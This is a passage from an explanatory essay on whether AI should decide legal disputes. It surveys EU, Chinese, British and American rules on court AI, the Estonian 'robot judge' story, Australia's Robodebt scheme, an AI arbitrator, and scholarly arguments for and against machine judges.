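People do not always prefer human decision-makers. *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials* cites an experiment in which 958 Dutch people rated automated decisions as more useful than those of human experts in some important legal matters. But *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* reports a 2018 American survey in which 56% thought it unacceptable to use algorithms to assess the risk posed by people up for parole, and 42% thought it acceptable.

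### Where governments draw the line

The European Union's AI Act classifies AI as high-risk if it helps a court research the facts and the law or apply the law to the facts. Courts may use such a system, but its makers must manage its risks, keep records and design it so that people can oversee it. These duties don't apply to software that only anonymises judgments or schedules hearings. The Act's preamble states that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity", but a preamble is not legally binding by itself.

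The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU delayed them by amending the Act in a regulation published on 24 July that year, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone systems, which usually include court software. The timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists 2028 as the year the whole Act is expected to be in effect. Until the duties apply, the limits on what European courts can delegate come mostly from national law and data-protection rules.

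China's Supreme People's Court set a similar limit in its December 2022 opinion on AI. Under the opinion, AI may assist judges but must not replace them, however advanced it becomes. Judges make the decision and are responsible for it, and may use AI output only as a reference. In the same opinion, the Court urged courts to adopt AI widely.

In *Same Words, Different Worlds*, Lim and Akdemir (2026) compare Chinese courts with those of the United States, Britain and Australia, and argue that shared terms such as "transparency" and "fairness" hide very different interpretations. The word "assist" can hide similar differences. Some Chinese courts have used software that warns judges when a draft judgment departs from earlier decisions in similar cases. Judges can override the warning, but those who worry about a superior's opinion may not feel free to. The software does not decide cases, but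 it could influence them more than an American risk score that judges routinely ignore.

Guidance for judges in England and Wales says that they are personally responsible for everything produced in their name. It accepts AI for tasks such as summarising text but doesn't recommend it for legal research or analysis. Lord Justice Birss of the Court of Appeal had already gone further. In 2023, before the first version of the guidance, he said that he had asked ChatGPT to summarise an area of law and had put the answer in a judgment.

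In July 2025 the American federal courts issued interim guidance that lets judges and their staff use AI, but warns them against delegating core judicial functions such as deciding cases, and tells them to check its output. That October two federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, acknowledged that members of their staff had used AI to draft orders that went out under the judges' names and contained serious errors. A rule that a human must have the last word is easy to satisfy on paper without real review, and the experiments suggest that the public would not notice.

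### The Estonian robot judge

Writers on this subject often mention Estonia as the exception. In March 2019 *Wired* reported that the country was designing a "robot judge" for small claims of up to €7,000. Newspapers and law reviews repeated the claim, as did *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, which describes Estonia as "prepared to let machines resolve some kinds of cases".

In February 2022, Estonia's justice ministry denied that it was developing an AI judge to replace human ones, for small claims or any other kind. It said the Estonian public sector had never had such a project or even an ambition for one. The ministry was looking for ways to automate steps in court procedure, a much more modest aim. For example, a machine can usefully check whether a creditor has filled in a form and paid the fee without weighing any evidence.

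The story was believable because Estonians already vote and file their taxes online. But it isn't evidence that people who are comfortable with digital services will accept machine judges, since nobody asked Estonians to accept them.

### Robodebt

Governments have been much more willing to automate decisions outside the courtroom. Between 2015 and 2019, Australia used a scheme now known as Robodebt to recover welfare payments from people who had supposedly received too much. The law based most of these payments on a person's earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office mostly had annual figures. Officials had previously done more to check with employers. Under Robodebt, the welfare agency asked the person to explain any discrepancy. If it got no satisfactory answer, its system divided the annual income by 26 and treated the result as the person's earnings for every fortnight.

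A student might earn nothing for 13 fortnights while on benefits, then get a job paying $2,000 a fortnight for the rest of the year. Averaged over the year, the student's income is $1,000 a fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $400 a fortnight, the system calculates an overpayment of $300 for each of the 13 fortnights on benefits, or $3,900 in total. The student owes nothing, but may have to find payslips from several years ago to prove it.

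Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that this kind of averaging did not comply with the law. In November 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt calculated this way was invalid. Justice Bernard Murphy, who approved a settlement in 2021, found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. A royal commission in 2023 called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

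Robodebt, which people often cite as a warning about AI, used no more than division. The law set a fairly precise rule that didn't call for mercy or fine judgement, and a computer with the right payroll figures could have applied it. The system failed because getting those figures cost money, so officials substituted a different rule that was cheaper to run. The students who coded the American bankruptcy statute similarly replaced a vague test with the poverty line, though by accident.

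The state previously had to establish what somebody had earned, but the scheme made the person disprove an estimate, which many were poorly placed to do. Having an official sign off each debt after a glance at the average would have changed nothing. The law required somebody to find out what the person had earned in each fortnight, and the scheme removed that step.

### An arbitrator that both sides choose

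Private parties can go further than courts in letting machines decide disputes, because they may agree on who settles them. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, a non-profit that runs one of the largest private dispute services in the United States, introduced an AI arbitrator. It started with two-party construction disputes that could be decided on documents alone, and both sides have to consent to its use.

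The system, which the association trained on past construction awards, summarises each side's claims and lets the parties confirm that the summary is accurate. It then analyses the evidence and drafts a decision. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it if necessary and issues the award. This is roughly as far as governments have gone in automating decisions. The association may have kept a human arbitrator for legal as well as commercial reasons, since a winner needs a court to be willing to enforce the award.

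Choices like these could reveal more than surveys do, because the parties have their own money at stake, but the choices are still hard to interpret. If an ordinary arbitrator would cost two firms $8,000 and the AI service $5,000, and they choose the AI, they have shown only that having a person do all the work is worth less than $3,000 to them. To find out whether it is worth anything to them, the association would have to offer both services at the same price and speed.

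Low demand would be equally ambiguous. If 60% of firms were willing to use the service and disputes paired them at random, both sides would be willing in only 36% of cases. Once a dispute has begun, the side that owes money may also refuse in order to delay payment. Agreement to use the service when the contract is signed is better evidence, because neither firm knows yet which of them will want a quick decision. Even so, a builder's willingness to let a machine decide a dispute over an invoice is little evidence of how a defendant would feel about a machine deciding a prison sentence.

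Grain merchants made a similar choice when they set up their own tribunals. But people who come to court once in their lives, without a lawyer, haven't chosen the judge or written the contract. A machine is acceptable in arbitration largely because the parties consent to it, which most defendants can't do.

### Cannot judge, or should not?

The American legal scholar Eugene Volokh argued in 2019 that we should assess a machine judge by its results. He proposed a contest in which experts compare a program's legal opinions with those of human judges. If the program persuades them as well as an average judge does, he argued, we should be willing to let it decide cases, however it works internally. Persuasion is a sensible measure in hard cases because they have no known correct answers to check the opinions against. Volokh also insisted that the machine has to be only as fair as human judges,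 not perfectly fair.

This argument rests on what machines can do, and later developments have supported it. Its weak point is the assumption that a persuasive opinion indicates a good decision. A skilled lawyer can write a convincing opinion for either the landlord or the tenant. If a language model can do the same, the persuasiveness of its opinion is no evidence of who should win. Experts could fix the test by checking whether the machine reaches the same result when irrelevant facts change, but they would first have to agree on which facts are irrelevant.

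Volokh's test also assumes that people care more about the product than about how it is made. Elisabeth Paar, a legal scholar at the University of Graz, denies this in a 2026 article. Paar argues that an AI can produce text that looks like a judgment without having judged anything. Judges have to question witnesses and read their behaviour, understand the social setting of a dispute, interpret the law in light of the facts, and give their actual reasons for the decision. Paar considers AI and judging structurally incompatible because machines lack all of these abilities, and the difference is one of kind that better technology will not remove.

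Paar presents this as a claim about what machines cannot do, but only part of it is. Evidence could count against that part. If a system assessed witnesses more accurately than judges do, for example, it would be odd to say that it lacked the skills for finding facts. The rest depends on what we mean by a judge. Paar relies on Wittgenstein's distinction between following a rule and merely behaving in accordance with it, and no test of behaviour can show that a machine is following the rule.

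Human judges do not always meet the requirement to give their real reasons either. In the war-crimes experiment, they left the defendant's character out of their opinions. Paar could answer that they fell short of an ideal that a machine cannot even attempt. But Paar also accepts that a society could make room for AI judges by radically rethinking what courts are for. If so, machines are incompatible with judging as democracies now understand it, and whether to keep that understanding depends on what people want.

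*The Rule of Law or the Rule of Robots?* raises a related objection, that nobody can hold a machine to account for a bad decision because it has no job, promotion or reputation to lose. American federal judges serve for life and so have less to lose than most people, but they can feel shame and others can blame them by name. The objection resembles Sherman Clark's argument for juries, and it would hold however accurate machines became.

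In 2019, the American legal scholars Richard Re and Alicia Solow-Niederman were more concerned with what would happen to justice if machines judged cases than with whether machines could do so. They distinguish *equitable* justice, in which judges consider the particular case and have room for mercy, from *codified* justice, in which standard rules apply consistently to everyone. Machines are better suited to codified justice, so courts that adopt them will tend to favour it. As people get used to quick, uniform decisions, they may come to value speed and uniformity more and individual judgement less.

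Language models have weakened the first step of this argument, since they can discuss mercy fluently and will decide by justice if instructed to. The pressure may still continue, because a court administrator can easily measure how many cases a system clears and how often it treats like cases alike, but not whether it was right to spare somebody. Robodebt shows how a uniform calculation can appeal to an agency with many cases and a small budget.

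The preference for human judgement is hard to use as a fixed guide if tastes change, as in the last step. The Swiss students wanted both empathy and consistency, but people like them may want a different mixture after twenty years of dealing with machines. If Re and Solow-Niederman are right, a government that automates everything short of the final decision while it waits for the public to accept AI judges will help bring about that acceptance.
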